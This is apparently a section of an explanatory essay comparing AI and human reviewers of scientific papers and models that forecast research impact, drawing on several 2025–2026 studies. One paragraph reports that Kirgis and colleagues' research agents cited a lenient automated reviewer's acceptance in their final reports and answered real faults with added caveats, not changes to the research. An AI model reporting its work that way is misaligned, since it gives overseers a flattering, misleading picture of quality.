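Scientists also favour familiar ideas. In Bao and colleagues' survey, they were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, although they rated those as less novel. They gave more than twice as much weight to how likely a hypothesis was to be true as to its novelty. Replacing AI judges with people would therefore remove a preference for AI-style prose but leave some bias against unusual ideas.

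### How AI reviewers compare with people

The best evidence for AI reviewers comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from AI agents. The scientists judged whether each one was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had backed it up.

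On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more false criticisms, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. An AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer had made, compared with 26% for another human. Newer models may well do better.

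The study limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviews contained nearly nine on average. This favoured the AI reviewers, because a reviewer who stops at the five best points will have a better average. Two AI reviewers also shared 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviewers, so a second AI opinion adds less than a second human one.

Finding faults is also a different skill from recognising excellent work. Prestigious journals had accepted all 82 papers, and the scientists rated the criticisms instead of the papers. An AI reviewer could do very well in this study without being able to tell which of the 82 papers was most important.

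*AiraXiv* (2026) reports that AI scores on AiraXiv, an open platform for human and AI papers, had a correlation of 0.43 with experts' decisions to accept or reject. Given one accepted paper and one rejected paper, the AI score was higher for the accepted one 78% of the time. AI-written papers got lower scores than human ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. This is a counterexample to the physics study, where the idea and the length were the same for every author, so style may have counted for more. The AiraXiv result is an average over all papers, and experts' decisions are a noisy standard.

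Tang and colleagues also ran an automated reviewer from Stanford on 165 of the FARS papers. Its average score was 5.00, well above the human reviewers' 3.23. It was lenient with weak papers but rated only three papers at 6 or more. Because Tang and colleagues compare averages, their figures don't show whether it would have picked the same best papers as the human reviewers.

The same Stanford reviewer recommended accepting early drafts by Kirgis and colleagues' agents, and the agents relied on that verdict in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It found many of the faults the human experts found, but listed them among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, with two bad papers, they can't tell a discerning reviewer from one that rejects everything.

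Training on experts' judgements helps models assess hypotheses. Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. On new pairs in biology, its choices matched the scientist's 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on which hypothesis was more likely to be true. For comparison, they found that two conference reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better.

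Bao and colleagues conclude that their model exceeds the agreement between reviewers, but the two figures come from different tasks. The model predicted one scientist's preferences between short hypotheses, whereas the reviewers compared whole papers. The pairs also came from the full range of ordinary hypotheses, so a model could reach 69% by spotting the poor ones and still be useless for choosing among the best.

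### Predicting results and impact

Some developers use no reviewer and instead train a model to predict what will happen to a paper or an idea. *LLM4Impact* (2026) forecasts a paper's citations over several years from its title, abstract, authors, institution, venue and references. *MIRAI* (2026) points out that older methods often needed citations from the first years after publication, which come too late to help someone choose what to read now. Information about authors and venues may improve a forecast on average, but it can't help rank 1,000 unpublished papers by a single AI system.

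Predicting experimental results would be more useful, since it might have helped Si and colleagues' reviewers see which ideas would disappoint. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains models to compare ideas by linking methods to the papers that first introduced them. A model trained on published papers will see few of the ideas that failed completely, because researchers seldom write those up. It may also have little relevant evidence to use when an idea resembles nothing in the literature.

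A model can match experts' overall results without judging individual papers well. In *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education*, Fletcher, Vu Khan and Greenhill Fletcher (2025) used GPT-4.1, a now outdated model, to score 822 business papers from Britain's national assessment of university research. They then set the grade boundaries to fit the share of papers that each of 11 universities had in each grade. The assessors had destroyed the grades of individual papers, so nobody could check whether GPT-4.1 gave the top grade to the same papers as the experts had.

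Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SciImpact*, come closest to testing whether AI models can recognise the very best work. They built 215,928 pairs in which one item had clearly more impact than the other, and asked models to pick the higher-impact item from the text alone. When one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, their best model was right 70% of the time. They also paired prize-winning papers with ordinary ones. Two small models trained for the task picked the winner of a best-paper award 75% of the time and the Nobel Prize paper 90% of the time. Models without this training, including o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged 61% and 74%.

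Those figures are much better than guessing, but choosing between two papers is an easy test. If the trained models compared a prize-winner with every other paper at a conference of 1,000 and were right 75% of the time, they would still prefer about 250 papers to the prize-winner. At 90%, they would still prefer about 100. The models could reduce the amount of reading, but people would have to do most of the selecting.

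The Nobel figure is probably too high as well. The models' training data may have included later textbooks and news reports about these discoveries, so their answers could reflect which work became famous. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing on papers that appeared after a model's training. A new AI-written paper has no such coverage, so a model would have to recognise its quality from the work alone.
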